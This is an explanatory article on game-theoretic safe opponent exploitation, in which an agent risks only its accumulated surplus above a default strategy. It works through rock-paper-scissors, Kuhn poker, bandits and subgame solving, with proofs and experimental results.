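# Departing from a safe default only with accumulated surplus

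## Paying for departures from a safe default: the basic rule

In game theory and machine learning, an agent is anything that acts repeatedly and receives a payoff each time, such as a poker program or a company choosing what to show on its website. An agent often has a default policy, a way of behaving that it can always return to, with results that are dependable because of a mathematical guarantee or a long record. The default may fall well short of the best the agent could do, but the agent has to depart from it to find out or to earn more, and departures can lose. One way to limit the losses is for the agent to track its surplus, which is how far its results are ahead of the default's. A departure may risk only that surplus, plus any small loss the agent agreed beforehand to accept. Researchers have worked out versions of this rule for repeated games, several kinds of machine learning,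 and cooperation between partners.

An agent may want to leave a safe default because the default can miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. The superhuman poker programs of the last decade are built on strategies that no opponent can beat on average. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, point out that such a strategy can forgo most of the value available against a fixed and flawed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, random play breaks even on average against every opponent, however weak. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) reports tournaments among 25 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, in which the program that chose its moves at random finished 20th.

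Programs that try to do better than the safe default expose themselves to losses. McCracken and Bowling's example is fictitious play, an old method that counts an opponent's past moves and plays the best reply to their frequencies. An opponent who knows the method can predict each move and win round after round. Businesses face the same difficulty even without an opponent. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical company whose web page brings in steady revenue. The manager suspects that other content would earn more, but fears how much revenue a learning algorithm would lose while testing it.

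### The budget and why it works

Number the rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round $t$ the agent receives a payoff $x_t$, and there is a benchmark $b_t$, the amount it wants to keep up with. The budget before the first round is the stake $L$, a fixed loss the agent accepts at the outset, which may be zero. After each round the agent updates the budget:

$$B_1 = L, \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t + x_t - b_t.$$

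Before departing from the default, the agent calculates the worst-case loss $w_t$, the furthest the payoff could fall below the benchmark in that round. It may depart only if $w_t \le B_t$; otherwise it plays the default.

The claim is that the agent's total never falls more than $L$ below the benchmark's total, and the proof is a short induction showing that the budget never goes negative. It starts at $L$, which is zero or more. Suppose it is zero or more before round $t$. If the agent plays the default, the payoff is at least $b_t$ and the budget does not fall. If it departs, the payoff is at least $b_t - w_t$, so the budget falls by at most $w_t$, and $w_t$ was no larger than the budget. Either way $B_{t+1} \ge 0$. Now add up the updates over the first $T$ rounds:

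$$B_{T+1} = L + \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t - L.$$

This holds after every round, not just at the end. The argument uses no probabilities and makes no assumption about how the departures turn out. It does require that the default meet the benchmark whenever the agent returns to it, and that no departure lose more than the assumed worst case. If the agent overestimates its budget, the guarantee no longer holds, whereas underestimating it only means missing some opportunities.

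Suppose a default guarantees 10 a day and actually brings 12, while a departure may bring as little as 7. With no stake, the agent has a budget of 0 on the first day. A departure could fall 3 short of the guarantee, so the agent has to play the default. Two days of the default build a surplus of 4, which covers the possible shortfall. The table shows an agent that departs as soon as it can and gets the worst outcome each time.

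| Day | Action | Payoff | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | Default | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | Departure | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | Default | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | Departure | 7 | 0 |

The five payoffs add up to 50, five times the guaranteed 10. If the departure on day 3 had brought 15 instead, the budget would have risen to 9, enough for three more departures in a row even if all of them went as badly as possible.

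### Where games supply the numbers

To use the rule, an agent must know a benchmark and a worst-case loss. Game theory provides both for two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available action, for instance a third each to rock, paper and scissors. Two strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium if neither player could gain by being the only one to change strategy.

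In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain average payoff against any opponent, and no other strategy can guarantee more. This payoff is called the value of the game. It is 0 for rock-paper-scissors, but it can be negative in other games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) uses Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with three cards and a single possible bet. The game's value to the first player is −1/18 of a unit per hand because the second player acts with more information. Against a perfect opponent, the first player can therefore do no better than lose an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand.

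The exploitability of a strategy is the value of the game minus the strategy's average payoff against the opponent's best reply. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability 0. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper has exploitability 1, since the opponent could choose scissors every time. If the benchmark is the value of the game, exploitability is the worst-case loss $w_t$ in the budget rule. Smaller departures have lower exploitability. For example, a player who chooses paper with probability one tenth, and otherwise mixes the three actions equally, has exploitability one tenth. McCracken and Bowling's agent considers every strategy whose exploitability is within the current budget and picks the one that does best against its model of the opponent.

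These are average payoffs, so the guarantee covers what the agent wins in expectation. Bad cards or an unlucky draw can still take its actual winnings below the benchmark. Hidden information complicates the accounts further, because a poker player sees what the opponent did and may never learn what the opponent would have done with other cards. Jeary and Turrini's algorithms therefore credit each hand as if the opponent had played the most damaging strategy consistent with the observed move. Their budget starts at zero, and on average it never exceeds the true surplus, which is what the induction needs. (They state the lemma as a strictly positive budget. The induction gives a budget of zero or more, and the result needs nothing stronger.)

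### What the default guarantees and what it would have earned

The unlucky agent in the table kept its promise but ended with 50, whereas five days of the default would have brought 60. Its departures used up all the surplus from the default's good luck, but the accounts never showed a loss because the benchmark was 10.

Suppose the benchmark is now 12, the amount the default would have earned in the same circumstances. Default days add nothing to the budget and a departure could reduce it by 5, so an agent without a stake never departs. This benchmark is stricter because the default always earns at least its guarantee. An agent that stays within $L$ of what the default would have earned therefore also stays within $L$ of what the default guarantees. The converse fails, as the 50 and the 60 show.

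Work on online learning usually expresses the stricter benchmark as regret, the difference between what some chosen alternative would have earned and what the agent earned. The alternative may be the default or the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Low regret to the best fixed strategy means that the agent has learned to do nearly as well as if it had known from the start which one to use. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) seek low regret of both kinds. They want regret to the default to stay below a constant however long the game lasts, and regret to the best fixed strategy to grow only like the square root of the number of rounds, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. They use the first bound to guarantee safety in symmetric zero-sum games. The value of such a game is 0 and an equilibrium strategy never loses on average, so an agent with constant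 regret to that strategy can lose at most a constant.

The choice of benchmark also determines how often an agent can depart from its default. Jeary and Turrini ran one exploiting algorithm with several defaults in a six-card version of Kuhn poker. The benchmark for each default was its own guarantee, even where that was lower than the value of the game. With a good default, which guaranteed −0.0611 units a hand, the algorithm won 0.2701 a hand from an opponent who played at random. With a crude default, which guaranteed only −0.0978, it won 0.4813. The crude default alone earned less than the good one against that opponent (0.0356 against 0.1407), so the gain came from the departures, and probably from a lower benchmark that filled the budget faster. The crude default did worse when the opponent played at random for 100 hands and then gave the best reply for the remaining 900. The agent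 using it lost 0.0472 a hand, while the agent with the good default lost 0.0352, though both stayed above their guarantees. The extra departures that a lower benchmark allows are therefore a disadvantage when the opponent turns out to be good.

### When the agent cannot see what it missed

An agent can often calculate a guarantee in advance, but it is harder to know what the default would have earned when the agent chose something else. The standard model of this difficulty is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each round the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's payoff, which is known as bandit feedback. An agent that always picks the same arm learns nothing about the others, so it has to depart from the default to get information as well as to collect gains.

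Wu and colleagues measure their agent against what the default arm would have earned, and treat two versions of the problem. In the first, each arm has a fixed average payoff with random noise around it, so the agent can estimate the averages from experience and use pessimistic estimates in its accounts. These are lower confidence bounds, which lie below the true values with a stated high probability, and the guarantee holds with that probability. In the second, payoffs can change arbitrarily from round to round, so estimates from past rounds are of little use. Here Wu and colleagues assume that the default arm has the same payoff every round, which makes the guarantee identical to what the default arm would have earned.

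In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from the rewards it receives, and its actions can have consequences that outlast the round. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward and moves the world to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy gives an action, or a mixture of actions, for every state. The budget proof relies on the assumption that the default earns its usual amount whenever the agent returns to it, which can fail in a Markov decision process. If a new way of running a factory brings 7 today but damages a machine, the default will earn less tomorrow, so the worst-case loss has to include all the later effects.

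### Paying for the first departure

The budget starts at zero and stays there if the agent has no stake and its default earns exactly the benchmark. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock every round, paper would always win. But the default, an equal mixture of the three moves, wins, loses and ties equally often, so it gains nothing on average, the budget never grows, and the agent can never switch to paper. Müller and colleagues note that the same thing happens in any symmetric zero-sum game whose equilibrium strategy uses every action. The manager in Wu and colleagues' story calls this "a chicken-and-egg problem", since a learner has to explore to do well but cannot explore because it might lose.

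An agent's first surplus can come from its opponents' mistakes. In many games, an equilibrium strategy profits from some errors, such as a poker opponent folding an unbeatable card. The literature calls these profits gifts. The agent gives up nothing to get them, but it has to wait for them, and a careful opponent may never make such an error.

An agent with a stake, meaning a total expected loss it may accept, can depart from the default without first building a surplus. Suppose the agent in rock-paper-scissors has a stake of one eighth of a unit. In the first round it plays paper outright with probability one eighth and the equal mixture otherwise. Against rock this earns an eighth of a unit on average, which doubles the agent's budget to a quarter. The budget doubles again in each of the next two rounds, so from the fourth round the agent can play paper every time. If the opponent switches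 to scissors at any point, the agent's total expected loss is still at most an eighth of a unit. Müller and colleagues use a stake of one unit.

The remaining source is an allowance, a shortfall that the agent tolerates in every round and that adds up if unused. The company in Wu and colleagues' example can tolerate losing a tenth of its revenue. For the default that brings in 12 a day, this lowers the benchmark to 10.8, so each default day adds 1.2 to the budget. After four such days, the agent can risk a departure that might bring in only 7. The total permitted loss grows along with the budget and reaches 438 after a year.

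McCracken and Bowling slow this growth by shrinking the allowance. In round $t$ they add the largest possible single-round loss divided by $t$, and they prove that the total expected shortfall cannot exceed the sum of the allowances so far. In rock-paper-scissors that sum is about 7.5 units after 1,000 rounds. It keeps growing, but ever more slowly, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Jeary and Turrini say the method's main drawback is that it is fully safe only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. The criticism is fair for a match of fixed length, where a loss of 7.5 units matters.

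All of these arrangements carry unused surplus forward, but some other methods described as using a budget do not. For example, Li and Huang's poker agent has a fixed limit on its expected loss in each hand, regardless of how much it has already won or lost. With a limit of a tenth of a chip, an opponent who always found the best reply could win 100 chips on average over 1,000 hands.

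## Repeated zero-sum games: risking only what the opponent has given away

McCracken and Bowling built their shrinking allowance into an algorithm called Safe Policy Selection. It runs alongside an opponent model, meaning any program that predicts what the opponent will do, and it limits how far the agent may act on the prediction. Write $r^*$ for the value of the game and SAFE($\varepsilon$) for the set of strategies with exploitability at most $\varepsilon$. The agent starts with a budget of $\varepsilon_1 = f(1)$, where $f(t)$ is the allowance for round $t$. In each round it plays the strategy $\pi_t$ in SAFE($\varepsilon_t$) that the model rates highest, sees the opponent's action $a_t$, and updates the budget:

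$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + f(t+1) + V(\pi_t, a_t) - r^*.$$

Here $V(\pi_t, a_t)$ is the average payoff of the agent's mixed strategy against the action the opponent took. The allowance must be positive in every round, and its average over all rounds must tend to zero. McCracken and Bowling set it to the largest possible loss divided by $t$, which meets both conditions.

Their proof considers an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply. The agent then loses its whole budget in each round $t$ and starts the next with only the new allowance, so its total shortfall after $T$ rounds is $f(1) + \dots + f(T)$. An opponent who waits for the budget to build up cannot take more than this, because the induction for the basic rule still applies, with each allowance treated as a deposit. But every allowance is positive, so the agent may be behind after any finite number of rounds,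 and the theorem therefore guarantees safety only in the limit.

The two conditions on $f$ allow the total to stay bounded. An allowance of a half in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on satisfies both, and it never adds up to more than one unit. The allowance is then equivalent to a fixed stake released gradually. But the later amounts soon become negligible, so an agent that has lost the early ones has almost nothing left to risk on another attempt.

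McCracken and Bowling tested the algorithm on the 24 prediction programs in their rock-paper-scissors tournaments, attaching it to one program at a time. Every pair of programs played 1,000 games in each of 50 tournaments. Scores rose significantly for 15 of the programs and fell significantly for none. The weakest program, Peterbot, lost 19,674 points over its 24 matches without the algorithm and finished 101 ahead with it. The score of the winner, Iocaine Powder, hardly changed (4,123 before and 4,116 after). Most of the benefit came from matches that a program had been losing badly. For example, RussRocker4's loss to Iocaine Powder shrank from 519 points to 14. That still exceeds the proven limit of 7.5, but the limit applies to expected payoffs. Luck typically moves the average of 50 such matches by three or four points, so a few results like this are unsurprising among hundreds of pairings.

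Safe Policy Selection occasionally shrank a program's winning margin. Knucklehead beat Peterbot by 803 points without it but by only 279 with it, and another program's lead over Peterbot halved. McCracken and Bowling suggest that even a slight change in a program's behaviour can lead an adapting opponent to play differently.

They also compared their algorithm with Hedge, a standard method from online learning. Hedge shifted probability between the random strategy and the model's recommendation according to which had earned more. In the long run, it guarantees an average nearly as good as either of them. Safe Policy Selection guarantees only the value of the game, and there is no proof that it will do as well as a good model, but it did better than Hedge in the tournaments. Hedge lowered Iocaine Powder's score by 191 points and left Peterbot 1,309 points behind. Safe Policy Selection scored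 significantly higher than Hedge with 16 of the programs and significantly lower with one.

### Gifts

Without the allowance, Safe Policy Selection would start with a budget of zero and would depend on the opponent's gifts to build one up. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm developed a poker algorithm that combined an equilibrium strategy with the opponent's observed habits and played the best reply to the result. The algorithm had no limit on its losses, and according to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in the paper that no algorithm could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. They later disproved the conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), first presented at a conference in 2012.

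They call an algorithm safe if its expected total payoff over $T$ rounds is at least $T$ times the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. An opponent's strategy is a gift if the agent has an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best reply. The opponent could have held the agent to the value of the game by playing a best reply to that equilibrium strategy, but did not.

They prove that a safe agent can depart from equilibrium play in exactly those games where the opponent can give a gift. (This excludes trivial games in which all the agent's strategies are equilibrium strategies.) One direction is easy to see. Suppose a gift earns the agent an average of $g$ above the value of the game. In the next round, the agent can play a non-equilibrium strategy with some probability and an equilibrium strategy otherwise. If that probability is small enough, the expected loss is at most $g$,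 even against the best reply.

For the other direction, suppose there are no gifts. Every strategy of the opponent is then a best reply to every equilibrium strategy of the agent. The agent therefore earns exactly the value of the game on average while it plays equilibrium strategies, so it has no surplus when it first departs from them. The opponent can give the best reply to that departure, which leaves the agent with less than the value on average in that round, and then play its own equilibrium strategy in every later round, which stops the agent from winning the loss back. The agent's expected total is below $T$ times the value, so the agent was not safe.

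Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Its only equilibrium strategy is the equal mixture, and rock, paper and scissors are all best replies to it because each averages zero. An agent without a stake can therefore never switch to paper, even against an opponent who always plays rock. But Müller and colleagues show that an agent with a one-unit stake can win an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

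Kuhn poker does have gifts, and the game is small enough to calculate them by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Both players put in one unit and receive one card, and the first player may bet another unit or pass. After a pass, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call or fold, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which describes a poker program trained to exploit weak play, lists the equilibrium strategies. The first player has one for each number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3. The player bets a jack with probability $\alpha$ and a king with probability $3\alpha$, and never bets a queen. If the second player bets after a pass, the first player folds a jack, calls with a king, and calls with a queen with probability $1/3 + \alpha$.

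Now suppose the second player bets every queen after a pass. If the first player holds the jack, the bet changes nothing, since the first player folds a hand that would have lost anyway. If the first player holds the king, the second player loses two units instead of one. The first player holds the king and the second the queen in one deal out of six, and the first player passes the king with probability $1 - 3\alpha$, so the mistake is worth an average of $(1 - 3\alpha)/6$ units a hand to the first player. That is a sixth of a unit when $\alpha = 0$ and nothing when $\alpha = 1/3$, because the first player then always bets the king and the second player never has the chance to bet a queen against it. An agent that knows several equilibrium strategies can gain by choosing the one that suits its opponent.

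Other errors in the same game are not gifts. At equilibrium, the second player bluffs with the jack a third of the time after a pass. If an opponent never bluffs, the first player can easily exploit this by folding every queen to a bet after a pass, since the bet always comes from a king. But against an equilibrium strategy, bluffing and passing with the jack are equally good. With $\alpha = 0$, a bluff against a queen wins one unit two thirds of the time and loses two units otherwise, for an average of zero, and a bluff against a king loses two. Passing loses one unit against either card, so both choices lose a total of two units over the two deals. The two choices are also equal for every other $\alpha$. If never bluffing is the opponent's only error, a safe agent without a stake can never begin to exploit it.

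### Risking what luck has won

When the opponent can give gifts, the agent needs to keep track of them. The obvious method, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call "risk what you've won", is not safe. It lets the agent risk what it has won so far, calculated by adding the actual payoff and subtracting the value of the game after each round. Two rounds of rock-paper-scissors are enough to show the problem.

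The agent has no surplus in the first round, so it plays at random. It wins with probability 1/3, which gives it a surplus of 1. That covers the worst possible loss, so in the second round it may play whichever move is best according to its model. An opponent who knows how the model works can predict that move and beat it, which brings the agent's total back to 0. If the agent tied or lost the first round, it has no surplus and plays at random again, for an average of zero in the second round. Its total therefore averages 0 after a tie and −1 after a loss. The three first-round outcomes are equally likely, so the agent expects to lose a third of a unit over the two rounds, although the value of the game is zero.

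Good and bad luck should cancel out, but the agent loses its lucky wins back to the opponent and has no way of recovering its unlucky losses. The induction behind the basic rule fails at the step where the agent returns to the default, because random play loses a third of its rounds and so doesn't meet its benchmark every time.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's repair, "risk what you've won in expectation", leaves out the agent's own luck. The agent knows the probabilities with which it mixed its moves, and after the round it sees what the opponent did. It can therefore credit itself with the average payoff of its mixture against that action, whichever move it happened to draw. Write $k_t$ for the budget before round $t$, starting from $k_1 = 0$, with $\sigma_t$ for the agent's mixed strategy and $v$ for the value of the game. The agent picks the strategy in SAFE($k_t$) that does best against its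 model, and then sets

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v,$$

where $u(\sigma_t, a_t)$ is that average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors random play averages zero against every move, so a lucky win adds nothing and the budget stays at zero. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm already averaged over the agent's mixture in the same way. Removing the allowance $f$ from their update gives this one.

The proof of safety has two steps. First, the budget never goes negative, by the same induction as for the basic rule, since the exploitability of the agent's strategy is at most $k_t$. Second, the budget follows the expected winnings exactly. The opponent has to act without knowing which move the agent draws in the current round, so the agent's expected payoff in that round equals the expected value of $u(\sigma_t, a_t)$. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

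$$E[\text{total payoff}] = Tv + E[k_{T+1}] \ge Tv.$$

The inequality holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm, remembers every previous round and adapts to them. It also holds when the opponent model is wrong, because the agent uses the model only to choose among strategies that are already safe enough. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a method that relies more heavily on its model. The method uses a set of strategies that contains the opponent's real one with high probability, so its payoff stays above the guaranteed level only with high probability. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, an opponent can make deliberate mistakes to mislead the agent and take advantage later, but on average it cannot take back more than it gave.

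Finding the best strategy in SAFE($k_t$) takes some computation, because the set contains infinitely many mixtures. For rock-paper-scissors, McCracken and Bowling solve a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the limits are linear. Poker strategies are more complicated because they must cover every card and every sequence of bets. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) represents a strategy by the probabilities it gives to whole sequences of actions. In that form, the strategies whose worst case stays above a chosen floor make up a region with flat sides, so linear programming still works. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a less direct method, in which the agent imagines an opponent who follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays the best reply to the agent. The agent's best reply to this imaginary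 opponent is also its best reply to the model among all strategies up to some level of exploitability, and raising $p$ makes the agent accept more exploitability.

### What a hand of poker reveals

In poker the agent needs the pessimistic accounts that Jeary and Turrini use, in which it assumes the worst about whatever it did not see. These accounts do not overstate the surplus on average. However the opponent mixes its actions, the effect is the same as if it drew a complete plan for the hand at random before the deal, fixing what it would do with every card in every situation. The agent credits itself with its average payoff against the most damaging plan that fits what it saw. The plan the opponent drew also fits, so the credit cannot exceed the agent's average payoff against that plan.

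This caution can make the agent credit itself with much less than the opponent gives away. Against an agent that plays the equilibrium strategy with $\alpha = 0$, the opponent who bets every queen gives away 1/6 of a unit a hand. Suppose first that both players show their cards after every hand, even when one of them has folded. The agent sees a queen bet in a third of the hands. The worst plan for the agent that fits this observation bets the queen and plays perfectly otherwise, so the agent credits itself with 1/6 of a unit for each of these hands. When the opponent holds another card, the agent sees no mistake and takes no credit. The budget therefore grows by an average of 1/18 of a unit a hand, a third of what the opponent gives away.

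In ordinary poker, a player who folds does not see the opponent's card, so the agent has to allow for every card the opponent might have held. If the agent folds a jack to a bet, the opponent may have bet correctly with a king, so the agent adds nothing to its budget. The agent learns that the opponent bet with a queen only when it holds the king, calls the bet and wins. This happens in one deal out of six, and the budget now grows by an average of only 1/36 a hand. The agent remains safe, but its budget omits five sixths of its surplus.

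### Saving up for full exploitation

An agent that risks its expected winnings uses them as they come in. When those winnings are small, it departs only slightly from the equilibrium strategy, for example by folding queens a little more often. Ganzfried and Sandholm also proposed two algorithms that save their gifts until they have enough to risk the full best reply to the opponent model. Until then, both play the equilibrium strategy that does best against the model.

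Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible, or BEFEWP, calculates the exploitability of the full best reply before every round. If the budget covers it, the agent plays the best reply in that round, and otherwise it plays the equilibrium strategy. Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation, or BEFFE, switches only once. It waits until the budget covers the best reply's exploitability multiplied by the number of rounds left, and then exploits the opponent until the end of the match. (The pseudocode for Jeary and Turrini's version of BEFFE has a different switching test, apparently a misprint, which would let an agent in the first player's seat start exploiting immediately.)

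To see the difference, suppose the Kuhn poker opponent who bets every queen also never bluffs with a jack, and otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy. The first player's best reply is to pass with every card and call a bet only with a king. This earns an average of 1/6 of a unit a hand, compared with 1/9 for the equilibrium strategy with $\alpha = 0$. A perfect opponent would respond by bluffing with every jack, which would reduce the first player's average to −1/6. The value of the game is −1/18, so the exploitability of this best reply is 1/9.

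With cards shown after every hand, the first queen the agent sees raises its budget to 1/6, and BEFEWP can play the best reply in the very next hand. If the opponent holds a king in that hand and correctly bets it, the budget drops by 1/9 to 1/18, and the agent returns to equilibrium play until it sees another mistake. BEFFE needs a budget of 1/9 for each remaining hand before leaving equilibrium play. In a match of 1,000 hands, its budget grows by 1/18 a hand on average and doesn't reach that level until about hand 667.

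Waiting gives BEFFE more time to study the opponent, and once it starts full exploitation it never has to stop. But in this example it waits through the first two thirds of the match, and it depends on the opponent still making the same mistakes at the end. If the opponent improves halfway through, BEFFE will start risking its surplus when the opponent is strongest.

### Defaults that fall short of equilibrium

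All these algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute for large games. Jeary and Turrini give the example of two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, which has about $10^{161}$ decision points. Poker programs solve a simplified version that groups similar hands and similar bet sizes, then translate the solution back to the real game. This loses detail, so the resulting strategy is somewhat exploitable. If such an agent measured its results against the value of the game, a strong opponent could push its budget below zero while it was still playing its default.

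This is why Jeary and Turrini measure each agent against what its own default guarantees. They call an algorithm prime-safe if its expected total over $T$ rounds is at least $T$ times that guarantee. The default meets the new benchmark by definition, so the proof works as before. They adapted all three algorithms to this benchmark and renamed them. BEFEWP became EEFEWP and BEFFE became EEFFE, with "epsilon equilibrium" (an approximate equilibrium) replacing "best equilibrium". The third became PRWYWE, for "prime risk what you've won in expectation". An agent with a single approximate equilibrium has no family of strategies to choose from, so it plays the same default whenever it is not exploiting.

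Besides allowing an imperfect default, the change creates surplus in games that have no gifts. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent's default plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. An opponent who always played paper would win 0.1 a round from it, so the benchmark is −0.1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the default averages zero, so the budget grows by 0.1 a round, as it would with an allowance of that size. Playing paper could lose 1, which is 0.9 below the benchmark, so after nine rounds the agent has enough budget to play paper every time.

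### Winnings in Kuhn poker

Besides the six-card game, Jeary and Turrini tested their algorithms in a version of Kuhn poker with four possible bet sizes. They took their four types of opponent from Ganzfried and Sandholm's experiments. Two of these are the random opponent and the dynamic one, which switches from random play to best replies after 100 hands. The equilibrium opponent plays a very close approximation to an equilibrium strategy. The sophisticated opponent starts from the same kind of strategy, but its probabilities may be off by up to 0.2 at each decision. The agent always acted first. It started with a model of the opponent based on its own default and adjusted that model to the actions it saw. Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and the agent saw both players' cards after every hand. Jeary and Turrini repeated each match 40,000 times.

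The table gives average winnings per hand in the game with four bet sizes, for agents whose default was very close to an exact equilibrium. That default guaranteed −0.0556 a hand, almost exactly the value of the game, so these results also indicate how the original algorithms would perform. The margin of error is below 0.001 throughout.

| Agent | Random | Sophisticated | Dynamic | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
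| Default only | 0.2389 | −0.0269 | −0.0176 | −0.0556 |
| EEFFE (one switch to full exploitation) | 0.3206 | −0.0265 | −0.0287 | −0.0556 |
| EEFEWP (full exploitation when affordable) | 0.4453 | −0.0175 | −0.0071 | −0.0551 |
| PRWYWE (spends gifts as they come) | 0.5826 | −0.0097 | 0.0024 | −0.0556 |

Risking the gifts as they came in worked best against every opponent who made real mistakes. Against the random opponent, PRWYWE won more than twice as much as the default, and against the sophisticated one it made up most of the first player's disadvantage. Its most impressive result was against the dynamic opponent, where it finished slightly ahead even though the opponent replied perfectly for nine tenths of the match and the first player can guarantee no better than a loss.

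EEFFE did worse against the dynamic opponent than an agent that never departed from its default. Jeary and Turrini note that the original BEFFE had the same weakness. This is probably because the agent saves the gifts from the first 100 hands and risks them near the end, using a model built largely from random play, when the opponent has long since stopped playing at random. EEFFE's average of −0.0287 is still well above the guarantee, which holds even when the agent misjudges its opponent in this way.

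There is almost nothing to win from the equilibrium opponent, so Jeary and Turrini overstate the results when they write that EEFEWP and PRWYWE brought significant benefits against all the types of opponent. Against the equilibrium opponent, PRWYWE earned the same −0.0556 as the default, and in the six-card game one of the agents using PRWYWE did slightly worse than its default alone (−0.0619 compared with −0.0612).

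The benefit is clearer for agents with poor defaults, but so is the drawback of a low benchmark. The crudest default came from a game with one bet size and guaranteed only −0.2972 a hand in the game with four. With PRWYWE, the agent using this default improved from 0.4323 to 0.6622 against the random opponent, from −0.2232 to −0.1547 against the dynamic one, and even from −0.0766 to −0.0571 against the equilibrium opponent. As in the six-card game, it did better than the agent with the good default against the random opponent (by 0.08 a hand) and worse against the dynamic one (by 0.157 a hand, or 157 units over a 1,000-hand match).

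Both test games are much smaller than real poker, where calculation time matters as much as winnings. Before every hand, PRWYWE has to find the best strategy within a new limit on exploitability. EEFEWP only has to find the ordinary best reply and check its worst case, so Jeary and Turrini think it may be more practical despite winning less. They believe PRWYWE's calculations are also feasible in no-limit hold 'em, but the strongest programs for that game already use their computing power during play to refine their strategies, and safe exploitation would need some of that power.

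## Poker programs that check each strategy's worst case before playing it

An agent can calculate an exact equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker, but rarely in larger card games. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, solved a shortened form of no-limit hold'em and a simplified version 0.02% of its size. In the simplified version, the second player's expected winnings were 35 thousandths of a big blind (the compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes) per hand, close to the true value of 37. But the first player's strategy from the simplified version could lose 112 thousandths per hand to a perfect opponent. A program may therefore estimate the game's value accurately and still have no default strategy that guarantees it.

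The opponent's mistakes are harder to find too. A competent player seldom folds an unbeatable hand and is more likely to call or raise slightly too often in many different situations. Each of these situations comes up rarely, and the cards usually stay hidden when a hand ends in a fold.

### A surplus inside a single hand

Programs for large games usually start with a default strategy for the whole game, which poker researchers call a blueprint. During a hand, the programs recalculate their strategy in finer detail for the rest of the game, called a subgame. Hidden information makes this risky, because the best strategy in a subgame depends on what the opponent could have won in other parts of the game.

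Brown and Sandholm use a coin game to explain the problem. Only the first player sees how the coin lands. That player can sell the coin, winning 0.50 if it landed heads and losing 0.50 if it landed tails, or let the second player guess which side it landed on. The first player loses 1 if the guess is correct and wins 1 if it is wrong.

Suppose the second player guesses heads and tails equally often by default. The first player then averages zero from a guess, so does best by selling heads and allowing a guess on tails, for an overall average of 0.25. The value of the game is 0, so the default has an exploitability of 0.25. But a first player who allows a guess on heads has passed up a sale worth 0.50, so the second player can safely guess tails 75% of the time. The first player's average from a guess then rises to 0.50 on heads and falls to −0.50 on tails. Both match the result of selling,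 so the first player can no longer average more than zero.

Brown and Sandholm call the forgone 0.50 a gift. It differs from the gifts in the previous section because the second player never learns whether the first player made a mistake. If the coin is heads, the first player has already given up 0.50, so the second player can safely let them win that much back. This slack lets the second player defend better against tails. It lasts only until the end of the hand, and the program uses it to make its own strategy less exploitable.

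To stay safe, a program must also divide the gift among all the subgames that might follow. The extra amounts it allows in them, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, must add up to no more than the gift. Suppose a public draw sends the players to one of two identical guessing rounds. If the program recalculates only the first round, it can always guess tails there. A first player with heads then wins 1 in that round and averages zero in the other, for an overall average of 0.50. But if the program also always guesses tails in the second round, a first player with heads wins 1 in both. The first player can then let the program guess with heads and sell with tails, which brings the first player's average back to 0.25 and cancels the program's improvement.

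The gift could also shrink if the program recalculated what happens after a sale. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm therefore counted a gift only when the better action would have ended the hand immediately, since recalculation cannot change the value of such an action.

These precautions left little surplus to use. In a small version of hold'em with three shared cards, the default strategy had an exploitability of 88.7 thousandths of a big blind. Recalculating without gifts reduced this to 30.05, and including properly divided gifts reduced it only slightly further, to 29.88. The program had to divide each gift among 1,755 possible sets of shared cards, and in many of the resulting subgames the share was of no use. Using the full gift in every subgame lowered exploitability to 24.87 but gave up the guarantee.

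Overspending doesn't always work so well. When Brown and Sandholm scaled the gifts by different amounts in one game, a factor of about 1,000 gave the best result, but a factor of 100,000 was worse than using no gifts. They also tested a method that has no safety constraints and assumes the opponent played the earlier part of the hand as the blueprint predicts. It usually did well, but in one game it raised exploitability from 41 to 397.

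### Measuring safety against the default's own weaknesses

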